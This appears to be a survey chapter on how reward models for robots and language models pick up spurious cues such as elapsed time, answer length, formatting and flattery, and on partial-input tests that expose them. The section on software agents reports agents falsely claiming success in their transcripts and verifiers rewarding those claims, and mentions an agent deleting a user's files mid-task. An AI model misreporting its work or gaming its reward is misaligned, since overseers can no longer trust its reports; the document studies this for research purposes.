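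Many evaluations contain only successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) points this out about OpenGVL, a public leaderboard that ranks 14 vision-language models by VOC. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that benchmarks made only of successful, steadily advancing demonstrations can't show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time.

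### Signed distances and stage labels

One way to weaken the link with time is to change what the network predicts. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train it on two frames, u and v, from the same expert video. The target is the signed distance between them,

(v − u) / (T − 1),

which is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. When an agent trains on this reward, it receives the predicted distance from each frame to the next. The network gets no information about either frame's position in the video, so it can't count frames.

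Signed distances also handle pauses better. If a robot stands still between frames 40 and 60 of a 101-frame video, the pair of frames has the target +0.2 in one order and −0.2 in the other. The two inputs look the same, so the best prediction is the average of the two targets, which is zero.

The main experiments used 100 successful videos per task, generated by scripted policies in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot tasks. Agents trained on TimeRewarder's reward plus a success signal reached near-perfect success on nine of ten tasks within 200,000 steps. Without the success signal, they completed no task in that time, although they learned parts of some. When Liu and colleagues removed the backward pairs, performance fell sharply on pushing with a stick and on putting a ball in a basket. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the model without backward pairs scored them as partial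 success.

The method has trouble with movements that return to the same place. In an example from the paper, a hand reaches for a drawer four steps before the end of the task and passes through the same position again one step before the end. A network given only single frames can't distinguish the two moments and estimates that 2.5 steps remain at both. Liu and colleagues suggest adding earlier frames to the input, which would separate the two visits but could also let the network count frames again.

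SARM changes the labels by dividing the task into stages. People watched demonstrations of T-shirt folding by human operators and marked where each stage began and ended. They discarded any trajectory with a serious mistake. Each stage's share of the progress scale is the average share of time spent on it. If flattening takes 40% of the time on average, every fully flattened shirt gets the label 0.4, however long the flattening took. Within a stage, the label still rises with time, so a pause in the middle of folding counts as progress.

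Chen and colleagues compared SARM with ReWiND, which uses t/T labels, on 36 attempts by robot policies at different points in their training. A third of the attempts had succeeded, a third had partly succeeded and a third had failed. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. They then trained folding policies by imitation, giving more weight to moments where the reward model predicted more progress. Starting from a crumpled shirt, the policy trained with SARM succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the one trained with ReWiND in 3. The two reward models also differ in architecture, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

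### Rewound, clipped and relabeled videos

Another approach is to edit the successful videos so that time no longer matches the label. ReWiND plays a video forward to a random frame and then backward for a random number of frames. If a 100-frame video plays to frame 60 and then rewinds by 20 frames, the label rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.4, while a frame counter would reach 0.8. The rewound frames keep their original labels but appear later in the input, so the network can no longer rely on position alone.

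Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this in Meta-World. They trained the reward model on five scripted demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, then tested it on 17 other tasks, using successful demonstrations and attempts by agents in training. They sorted the attempts into failures, near-successes and successes, and checked whether the average rewards ranked the three groups correctly. In both columns of the table, 1 is a perfect rank correlation.

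| Version of ReWiND | Agreement with frame order, new demonstrations | Agreement with outcome, agents' attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| With positions marked for every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Marking every position improved the score on demonstrations and worsened it on real attempts, as expected if the network used position as a cue. However, the difference is small. Swapping two neighboring groups in one task lowers that task's correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.71 is equivalent to about four swaps across 17 tasks, and the fall from 0.82 to 0.56 without rewinding is equivalent to about nine.

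SARM also uses rewound videos. Removing them barely changed its squared error on held-out demonstrations, which went from 0.009 to 0.008, but the number of correctly grouped folding attempts fell from 35 to 30 out of 36. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, the error stayed at 0.013 while the number of correctly grouped attempts fell from 30 to 27. The benefit of rewinding therefore did not show up in the error on demonstrations.

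Rewinding can't add events that the original video doesn't contain, such as the spilled nuts that ReWiND failed to penalize.

RoboReward predicts a single score from 1 to 5 for the end of an attempt, instead of using frame-by-frame labels. Its training data combine successful demonstrations from many robots with RoboArena's human-scored attempts. Lee and colleagues created low-scoring examples from the successes by changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might come with the command to clean the pot. They also created some by cutting the video off early. Language models wrote the new instructions and rejected examples whose scores didn't fit.

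A relabeled video keeps its full length but has a low score, so elapsed time can't explain the score. Clipping shortens a video and usually lowers its score, so clipping alone would make length a cue for success.

The average error of the smaller RoboReward model was 0.845 points with both edits, 1.075 without clipping and 1.450 without either. The underlying language model had an error of 1.032 before this training, so training on successes and RoboArena alone made it worse. But most of the test set came from the same editing process, which favors a model trained on edited videos. On the 1,000 test videos from RoboArena, whose failures are real, the three errors were nearly the same, at 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797. The edits evidently helped the model recognize edited failures on many robots, but the results don't show that they helped it recognize real ones.

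### Learning from real failures

Real failures have no obvious t/T label, because a robot that drops a cup at the end of a video has not made 100% progress. Robometer doesn't need one because it compares whole trajectories. It learns to predict t/T on successful demonstrations and to choose the better of two videos. Each pair contains a success and a failure, a normal video and a rewound one, or a video that matches the instruction and one that doesn't. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length to choose between them.

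Liang and colleagues tested three versions on 976 new trajectories from three institutions. The table gives VOC for the successful trajectories and Kendall's tau for the ordering of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
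| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Plus comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to rank attempts doubled, but VOC hardly changed. In a separate simulated test, adding comparisons without failures lowered VOC from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised Kendall's tau from 0.63 to 0.74. Choosing by VOC would have selected the model that was worse at recognizing failure. A frame counter gives every complete video the same final score, so its Kendall's tau would be zero.

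A comparison of whole trajectories doesn't show when the failure happened. A failed attempt can make progress for most of its length, and a successful one can include a drop. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, therefore add comparisons within a trajectory. A language model and human annotators marked stalls, losses of progress and recoveries in recordings of real robots. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the predicted progress after the drop must be lower than both the value before it and the value after the recovery. The penalty for a frame with predicted progress p is

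max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²,

where a is the prediction before the drop, r is the prediction after the recovery and m is a margin. With a = 0.60, r = 0.65 and m = 0.05, a prediction of 0.62 after the drop costs 0.07² = 0.0049, and the penalty disappears at 0.55 or below. Nobody has to decide exactly how much progress the drop undid. Successful videos without such events still get labels based on time, which set the overall scale.

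In controlled tests on four simulated tasks, combining time labels with these relations improved policies more than either did alone, and more than combining time labels with comparisons of whole trajectories. On real robots, policies trained with the full system for 30 minutes succeeded in 60.0% of trials on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer, and in 90.0% of trials on three easier tasks, compared with 81.7%. The full system uses a newer language model than Robometer, so some of this gain may not come from the relations. The ordering is also no longer fully automatic, because people had to review every recording.

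### A benchmark with errors and recovery

ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings compiled by Wang and colleagues, is the clearest attempt to test progress estimates during mistakes. In each recording, a real robot either turns parcels so that their labels show or scans medicine bottles and puts them away. Human operators controlled the robot in most recordings, but in 244 of the bottle recordings a policy controlled it and a person stepped in to correct mistakes. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames with errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object.

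The reference value rises through each stage, falls during a marked error and then rises again until the stage ends. It falls no faster than it had been rising. If progress is 0.40 when the error begins and had been rising by 0.01 per frame, a ten-frame error lowers it to 0.30. This limit is a convention, since dropping a bottle can undo much more work in the same number of frames. The benchmark measures rank correlation with these reference values because VOC, which uses frame order, would penalize a model for correctly lowering its estimate.

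Wang and colleagues compared SARM with their own model, REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and favors estimates close to the previous one. On the bottle task, REMORA had a slightly lower average error than SARM (3.3 against 3.5 on a 100-point scale) but also a lower rank correlation (0.959 against 0.978). REMORA was better on both measures for parcels, although only one of the 196 recordings in that test contained a mistake.

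The bottle test had 25 such recordings among 120, and marked errors make up only about 3% of the task frames in the bottle data. The scores also average over all recordings, so a model that ignored every error could still do well. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark tests how a model scores setbacks, but not whether it gives a low final score to a failed attempt.

### The excerpt rule in T-REX and D-REX

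Position in time can also become a cue when separate trajectories are ranked. To keep the opening of a good Atari game from ranking above the end of a bad one, Brown and colleagues required that the excerpt from the better game never start earlier than the excerpt from the worse one. As a result, the better excerpts tend to start later. Suppose both games last 1,000 steps, the worse excerpt starts at a random step, and the better one starts at a random step no earlier than that. The worse excerpts then start at step 500 on average and the better ones at step 750. A reward equal to the number of steps since the start of the game would order every pair correctly, except those that start at the same step, without any information about how well the agent was playing. Testing on held-out pairs cut by the same rule would not reveal that a model had learned this cue.

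The Atari networks received only a few frames at a time and no step counter, so they would have had to infer elapsed time from the images, which is possible in some games. In Breakout, bricks disappear as the game goes on, although fewer bricks are also a sign of good play. In Enduro, the change in lighting in D-REX's highest-rewarded frame may reflect how long the race had lasted as well as how far the car had gone.

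Starting both excerpts at the same step would still prevent the opening of a good game from being compared with the end of a bad one, and the starting time would no longer predict the rank. But a bad game may end early. If it ends at step 400, the better game's states after that step have no counterpart, and they may be the most valuable part of the demonstration.

### Filling a glass at constant speed

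In some tasks, time and progress coincide even when the labels are correct. If water flows into an empty 200-milliliter glass at 10 milliliters per second, the glass is half full after 10 seconds and full after 20. A model that measures the water level and a model that measures time make the same prediction for every frame.

TimeRewarder gives a theoretical reason why time is a reasonable label. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 until the task is finished and that the expert always takes the shortest route. The value of a state on the expert's path, meaning the best total reward still available from it, is then minus the number of steps left, so the time remaining measures progress exactly. The argument doesn't cover behavior that differs from the expert's, such as pouring water beside the glass.

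Elapsed time is still a spurious cue by the definition used here, because waiting with the tap closed adds time but no water. The successful videos don't show this, since the tap is open in all of them. Videos with different flow rates help only if they keep their original timing. At 20 milliliters per second, the glass is full after 10 seconds instead of 20, so a model that counts seconds can't fit both recordings. If the developer resamples both to 16 frames, they look the same again. A recording in which the tap runs dry would distinguish the two models with or without resampling.

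An agent might train on a reward equal to the increase in predicted progress at each step. If predicted progress depends on the water level, the agent gets a reward only when water reaches the glass, but if it depends on time, the agent gets the same reward whether it pours, spills or stands still, so it has no reason to learn to pour.

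## Style and length of text

In text, a trajectory is the sequence of words that a language model writes, such as an answer to a question or a transcript of an agent's comments and commands, with their results. A reward model for text usually reads the whole sequence and outputs a single score, instead of adding up a reward for each step. It therefore favors longer texts only if it has learned to, whereas a sum of rewards can increase simply because there are more steps.

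Three rules can order texts without a judge. They rank a larger language model's output above a smaller one's, output from a good prompt above output from a bad one, and code that passes its tests above code that fails them. But models and prompts also differ in style, so a rule that always ranks one model or prompt above another repeats the same style difference across thousands of pairs.

### Larger models above smaller ones

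Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, ranked answers from five versions of LLaMA, a family of language models not trained as assistants. The versions differed in size (30, 13 or 7 billion parameters) and in their prompts, which contained one to five sample conversations. Each version answered the same 10,000 questions, and each answer received its version's fixed rank.

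The top version also had different sample conversations, written to be longer and more carefully formatted. One gives a recipe as a list of ingredients and numbered steps. The rule ranks this version's answer above the other four, so in four of the ten pairs it favors length and layout by design. The prompt also mattered more than model size. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter model with the longer samples won 52 of 160 comparisons against a fixed opponent, while the 30-billion-parameter model with the ordinary samples won 39. GPT-4 may itself have favored the longer answers, so these figures don't show how much better their content was.

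Many of the resulting pairs were wrong, because a large model sometimes writes a bad answer. Kim and colleagues threw out answers with phrases such as "I don't know". They also kept a pair only if the winner was longer than the loser or longer than M − S/2, where M is the mean length of the five answers and S is their standard deviation. Suppose the answers have 200, 400, 500, 600 and 800 characters, so that M is 500, S is 200 and the threshold is 400. They would keep a 500-character winner even against the 800-character answer, but would drop a 200-character winner against any of the others.

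The filter was meant to remove failed answers, which are often very short, without teaching the reward model that longer is always better. But it never deletes a pair in which the longer answer wins, so it strengthens the link between length and rank.

Kim and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs that people had ranked for helpfulness. It ordered 65.2% correctly, compared with 59.4% for always picking the longer answer and 55.5% for a reward model trained without the filter. They concluded that the filter prevents a length bias. The model's higher score than the longer-answer rule shows that it used something besides length. But the gain of almost ten points from the filter could come from cleaner pairs or from a stronger preference for length, which helps on a test where people usually chose the longer answer.

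The labels also depended on another reward model, trained on data from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, because a second filter kept only the pairs on which that model agreed with the rule. A model trained only on StackExchange data scored 63.7%, so the size and prompt rule added little on this test.

Ranking answers by the size of the model that wrote them can also favor shorter answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from a small model with answers from an even smaller one in the same family. In all three of their datasets, the larger model's answers were shorter on average. Answers from Qwen 2.5 models averaged 709 tokens (words or pieces of words) at 3 billion parameters, 777 at 1.5 billion and 1,318 at 0.5 billion. The researchers suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the maximum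 length.

They used these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model to make the winning answers more probable relative to the losing ones, without a separate reward model. Training on the pairs from the two larger Qwen models raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The benchmarks included mathematics and programming, so the model evidently learned more than style from the pairs.

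Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. Its labels matched the size rule's on 80.5% of them, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave almost the same benchmark average (62.9). But the resulting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on the rule's labels. Both models were trained on the same answers, so the difference probably came from a preference for length that GPT-4o introduced and the rule did not have.

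A rule that prefers the larger model's responses also rewards that model's weaknesses. The Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was worse than the one with 1.5 billion at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (57.6 against 71.1 on a 100-point scale). Training the 8-billion-parameter model on this pair lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training it instead on a conventional dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the size rule explains at most part of the drop.

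### What one extra heading can do

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues isolated one element of style, the number of bold section headings. They took a model that normally writes about six per answer and trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Average number of bold headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
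| Preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the examples moved it towards their three headings, but training it to prefer three headings over two led it to turn nearly every word into a heading. The pairs showed only that more headings were better, and training pushed the model in that direction far beyond the range of the data, as happened with the spinning arm in Reacher.

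The number of headings was the stated goal in this experiment, and it alone determined the rank. In ordinary data, other differences between the answers also matter, so one extra heading would probably have a much smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that a small difference in style between two writers can have a large effect if it is always in the same direction.

### Good prompts above bad ones

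*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) avoids differences between models by using the same model to generate both answers, each from a different prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one, and the method ranks the answer to the first prompt higher. To limit unrelated differences, *RLCD* words the two prompts as similarly as possible, often changing only a short description in parentheses.

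Similar prompts can still produce different texts, since a model trying to be unhelpful may write less. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of length, reports that the answer labeled better is also the longer one in 63.1% of pairs in RLCD's helpfulness data. The study compared RLCD with two datasets labeled by people. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, ranked by annotators, and Stack contains technical answers, ranked by upvotes. For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model based on LLaMA 7B, and then a policy on that reward.

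| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Annotators | Upvotes | Prompt rule |
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training the policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training the policy | 230 | 257 | 94 |

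Each correlation between length and reward score is calculated across eight answers to the same question. These correlations are much stronger than the link between length and rank in the data, and WebGPT, the dataset where that link is weakest, produced the strongest correlation. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and that their confident predictions usually favored the longer answer, whether or not it was the right one. A weak cue that is easy to learn can dominate the score when most of what makes an answer good is hard to learn.

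The 80% accuracy on RLCD also looks better than it is. Yang and colleagues compared their own reward models with 2,000 human judgments. Using answers from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the models agreed with people on 64.4% of pairs for helpfulness and 52.4% for harmlessness. The two papers trained their models separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But we would expect such a gap if some of the features that reveal which prompt produced an answer don't matter to people.

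Yang and colleagues tested an AI judge by keeping the same pairs of answers and having the model that wrote them choose the winners. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the rule's labels over the one trained on the model's labels in 86.3% of helpfulness comparisons. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this fell to 47.3%, so the larger model's judgments were about as useful as the rule.

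### How much of the improvement was length

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On RLCD, the reward rose by 0.94 overall but by only 0.25 among answers of similar length, so about 27% of the gain did not come from longer answers. The share was 2% on WebGPT and 53% on Stack, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

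They also replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on length,

1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the number of tokens and L is a target, set to 120 for RLCD. An answer of 60 tokens earns 0.5 and one of 120 earns 1, whatever it says. The policy trained on this formula won 64% of comparisons with the starting model, against 63% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and they may have favored length themselves.

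But length alone doesn't explain the 64%. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 52%, although those answers were longer than the trained policy's (117 tokens on average, against 98). Training penalized the policy for departing from the starting model's way of writing, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that this made it reach the target with more description instead of repetition. That would mean the content improved even though the reward had no information about it.

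When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between reward and length fell to about zero on WebGPT and Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The correlation may have persisted on RLCD because the good prompt also produces features, such as a more engaged tone, that are more common in long answers.

### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

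Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (agreeing too eagerly with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had gone through the same model. Three people voted on each pair, and the researchers compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models.

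These reward models were all trained on Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets. The paper describes its labels as human, but language models helped produce some of the datasets, so the labels come from mixed sources. None of the pairs in the collection were ordered purely by model size, so the results show what reward models can learn from preference data in general rather than from one automatic rule.

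The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. The strong preference for lists isn't necessarily a mistake, since people also tended to choose them, and the models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the models favored much more than people did. It averaged 39.4% across all five features, but some of this may be noise, because a majority of three people is not very reliable when opinions are divided.

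Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward model's error was much larger for jargon than for lists. As with length on WebGPT, the strength of a cue in the data poorly predicted the size of the reward model's error.

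The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These models chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. People chose it in about 50%, and the reward models were close to that figure. Replacing an ordering rule with an AI judge can therefore remove one stylistic bias but introduce another.

### When the longer answer is better

Longer answers often contain more correct information, so a preference for them may be justified. Suppose one answer states three correct facts in 60 words and another states six in 120. A reward model that prefers the second could be responding to the number of facts or to the length. Padding the first answer to 120 words without adding facts, or compressing the second to 60 without removing any, would distinguish the two explanations.

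An example from the RLCD paper shows why this is difficult with real text. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, a model trained by imitation named only the light bulb. The model trained with RLCD wrote more than 100 words, which Yang and colleagues considered clearly more comprehensive. The longer answer adds correct items, such as the phonograph, but it also returns to the light bulb several times and credits Edison with the video camera, which others invented. A single preference for the whole answer doesn't show which of these additions the reward model valued.

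Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, which controls for length but not content. This method can understate real progress, because a policy that learns to include more correct facts will usually write more, and the method attributes that part of the gain to length.

Rewriting instead aims to change length while keeping content fixed, but an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues shows how easily a rewrite can add content. The short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging and cycling as examples, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about the stress hormone cortisol. It is wordier and uses more jargon, but it is also more informative, so a preference for it would be weak evidence of a length bias.

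The human votes partly solve this problem. If the rewrite added something useful, people should prefer it too, and the reward model's choice then counts as correct. But people can also mistake a long or technical answer for a good one. For factual questions, checking each claim would be a better standard, but it takes much more work than asking which answer is better.

### Software agents that describe their own success

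Content is easier to check in software, because a computer can run the code. A coding agent given a bug report reads files, runs commands, edits the code and comments on what it is doing. Tests that the agent can't see then determine whether the resulting patch (the set of changes to the code) passes or fails. A reward model called a verifier learns from many labeled attempts to predict the outcome, so it can later choose between attempts without running tests.

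The agent's comments also help to predict the outcome. An agent that has fixed the bug often ends with a confident summary, but so does one that has mistaken a failed fix for a working one. Deleting the summary would not change the quality of the patch, so the summary is a spurious cue for judging the patch.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained such a verifier from a 14-billion-parameter language model. It takes the bug report, the transcript and the patch as input and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). This is classification rather than pairwise ranking, but the aim is similar, since every passing attempt should score above every failing one.

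The verifier was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. One agent made 26 attempts at each problem, and the verifier picked one of them. Other versions of the verifier were then trained without parts of the input.

| Input to the verifier | Accuracy on single attempts | Problems solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full transcript | 71.8% | 42.8% |
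| Transcript without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

For comparison, a typical single attempt solved 34.4% of the problems, and a perfect verifier would have solved 64.4%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, although the patch alone determines whether an attempt is correct.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. Removing only the thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Removing the whole transcript lowered it by 5.2 points, but a transcript also contains the commands and their output. If the agent ran the program and it crashed, the crash is real evidence about the patch, and a good verifier should use it.

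One failed attempt at a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, gives more direct evidence of a spurious cue. The verifier wrongly predicted that the attempt had succeeded. Jain and colleagues looked for the passages with the largest attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each part of the text. The top two were the agent's own claims of success, including that it had handled edge cases and that the fix worked. This is a single case, and attention weights don't prove that a passage caused the prediction. Rewriting the claims without changing the patch would be a stronger test.

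To compensate, Jain and colleagues combined the verifier with tests written by another agent. The verifier first keeps the attempts it scores highest, and the tests then mostly determine which of those is chosen. The verifier alone solved 42.8% of the problems, the tests alone 43.7%, and the two together 51.0%. The two methods evidently make different mistakes. A false claim of success can't make a failing test pass, and the verifier can distinguish between attempts that pass the same number of tests.

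### Which agent wrote the transcript

The training data for a verifier often mixes transcripts from several agents. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), for example, used attempts by Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4, with labels from tests. If one agent succeeds more often, its writing style becomes a cue for success. Suppose agents A and B each supply half of the transcripts, and A passes 60% of the time while B passes 30%. A verifier that identifies the agent and predicts success for A and failure for B is right on 65% of attempts without assessing the code, compared with 55% for always predicting failure.

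This cue doesn't help a verifier choose between attempts by the same agent, so a test that requires such choices would not reward using it. Shum and colleagues ran this kind of test, having their verifiers pick the best of 32 attempts by one model at each problem, but the test was incomplete. Two early verifiers improved the share of problems solved by nearly the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points), but when the researchers used them as rewards for training an agent, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

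Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the verifiers ranked all the attempts, including the mediocre ones, and how closely their scores matched the real chance of success. The better verifier's AUC, the probability that a passing attempt scores above a failing one, was 0.095 higher. They do not attribute the collapse to style. But a verifier that scores confident failures highly would have the same two weaknesses, and training an agent on it would encourage such failures.

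The amount of training data also mattered. Some verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts made worse choices as the number of candidates grew, because each additional candidate was another chance for a wrong attempt to receive a high score.

Developers of coding agents now know this problem well. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) lists sensitivity to stylistic patterns among the weaknesses of verifiers that don't run the code. *Dockerless* (2026) trains a verifier to judge a patch by exploring the code around it, and trains only on explorations whose verdict matched the hidden tests. This verifier never reads the original agent's transcript, so a boast at the end of the transcript can't influence it, but misleading comments inside the patch still could.

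A verifier that ignores the transcript can miss some bad behavior, because not all of it shows in the patch. *SWE-Critix* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that evaluate only the final result from those that also look for undesirable behavior along the way. For example, an agent might fix the bug correctly but delete a user's files in the process. To detect this, a verifier needs the record of commands, but not the agent's assessment of its own work.

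## Tests that withhold part of the input

A developer who suspects that episode length reveals the ranking can train a second model on only the lengths. If that model orders most held-out pairs correctly, a reward model could do the same without evaluating the behavior. This is a partial-input test, which withholds information the task requires and measures how well a model can still predict the labels. The live-long baseline, which trained Atari agents with a reward of +1 per step, is a similar test at the policy level.

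### Natural language inference without the premise

The test became widely known through natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." With a different premise, the same hypothesis could be false, so the hypothesis alone should not determine the label.

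Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. They were given photo captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis for each label (entailment, neutral and contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that was given only the words and two-word phrases of the hypothesis. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

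The workers' habits explain much of this. To write an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral sentences they added a reason or purpose, so "because" became a clue to that label. For contradictions they used "nobody" and "no", or described an active person as sleeping. Even "cat" signaled a contradiction, probably because many of the captions described dogs. Length was another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words and 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

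Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. These included SNLI, where it scored 69.0%.

In the FN+ dataset, a program replaced a word in each sentence, and the label depended on whether people accepted the replacement as a paraphrase. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical. In samples of 50 sentences, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of those the network correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. The network had probably learned to detect ungrammatical sentences, much as a reward model can learn to detect noise.

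On another dataset, SPR, the network scored 86.6% without the premise, higher than the best published result with it (80.6%). General knowledge was often enough to answer correctly. For example, experts are sentient and campaigns are not, regardless of the premise. A high score on partial input can thus have a legitimate explanation. Similarly, a model that sees only the last frame of a robot video may correctly detect that the cup is on the shelf.

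### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set in two. They called the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly "Easy" and the rest "Hard". They tested three leading NLI models of the time, all of which read both sentences. The table gives the models' accuracy on SNLI.

| Model | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
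| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The paper concludes that the models relied heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis. The drop of more than 20 points is consistent with this, but the Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording. The models can't have relied on these artifacts alone, since a model that copied the classifier's answers would have scored zero on the Hard examples.

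### Data that models wrote or altered

Replacing SNLI's crowd workers with language models made the artifacts stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the same instructions as the workers. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 86% on hypotheses from Mistral 7B, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their wording more.

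More recent datasets have the same problem when a program creates the worse example by damaging a good one. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score answers to questions about images. One of their datasets, POVID, pairs a standard answer with a lower-ranked copy that has errors injected, so no person has to compare the two. A reward model trained and tested on POVID ordered 100% of the test pairs correctly, and still ordered 99.5% correctly without the images.

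The injected errors often added descriptions unrelated to the question, and the text-only model could learn to penalize those. Accuracy fell only slightly on a subset in which longer and shorter answers won equally often, so length wasn't the main cue. The reward model trained with the images didn't learn to rely on them. It still scored 98.8% on POVID when the researchers removed the images from the test, and its accuracy fell as low as 47.8% on other datasets.

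An error can also leave a trace in the structure of a trajectory. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a program injects one error into an agent's run and a judge has to find the faulty step. In 310 of the 311 runs from one agent, ALFAgent, the faulty step was the last one with recorded reasoning, because the program recorded none after it resumed the run. A rule that always picks that last step is therefore right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, which read the runs, found the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

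### Six tests for ordered trajectories

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe choosing which part of the input to keep, reducing the training and test examples to that part, training a new model from scratch, and testing it. Training from scratch matters because a reward model already trained on the full input may behave unpredictably when part of it is missing.

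For ordered trajectories, the new model receives two reduced trajectories and predicts which one ranks higher. The table lists six ways to reduce them.

| Test | What the model sees | What it can't see | Score if there is no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Number of steps or words | All content | 50% |
| First frame only | Opening frame | All later behavior | 50%, if starting states don't depend on rank |
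| Image border only | Outer strip of each frame | Center of the image | 50%, if nothing relevant happens at the edges |
| Shuffled frames | All frames in random order | Order and motion | No fixed value; compare with ordered frames |
| Time stamp only | Step at which each excerpt starts | Images and actions | 50%, if starting times don't depend on rank |
| Answer without prompt | The answer | The question | No fixed value; compare with the full input |

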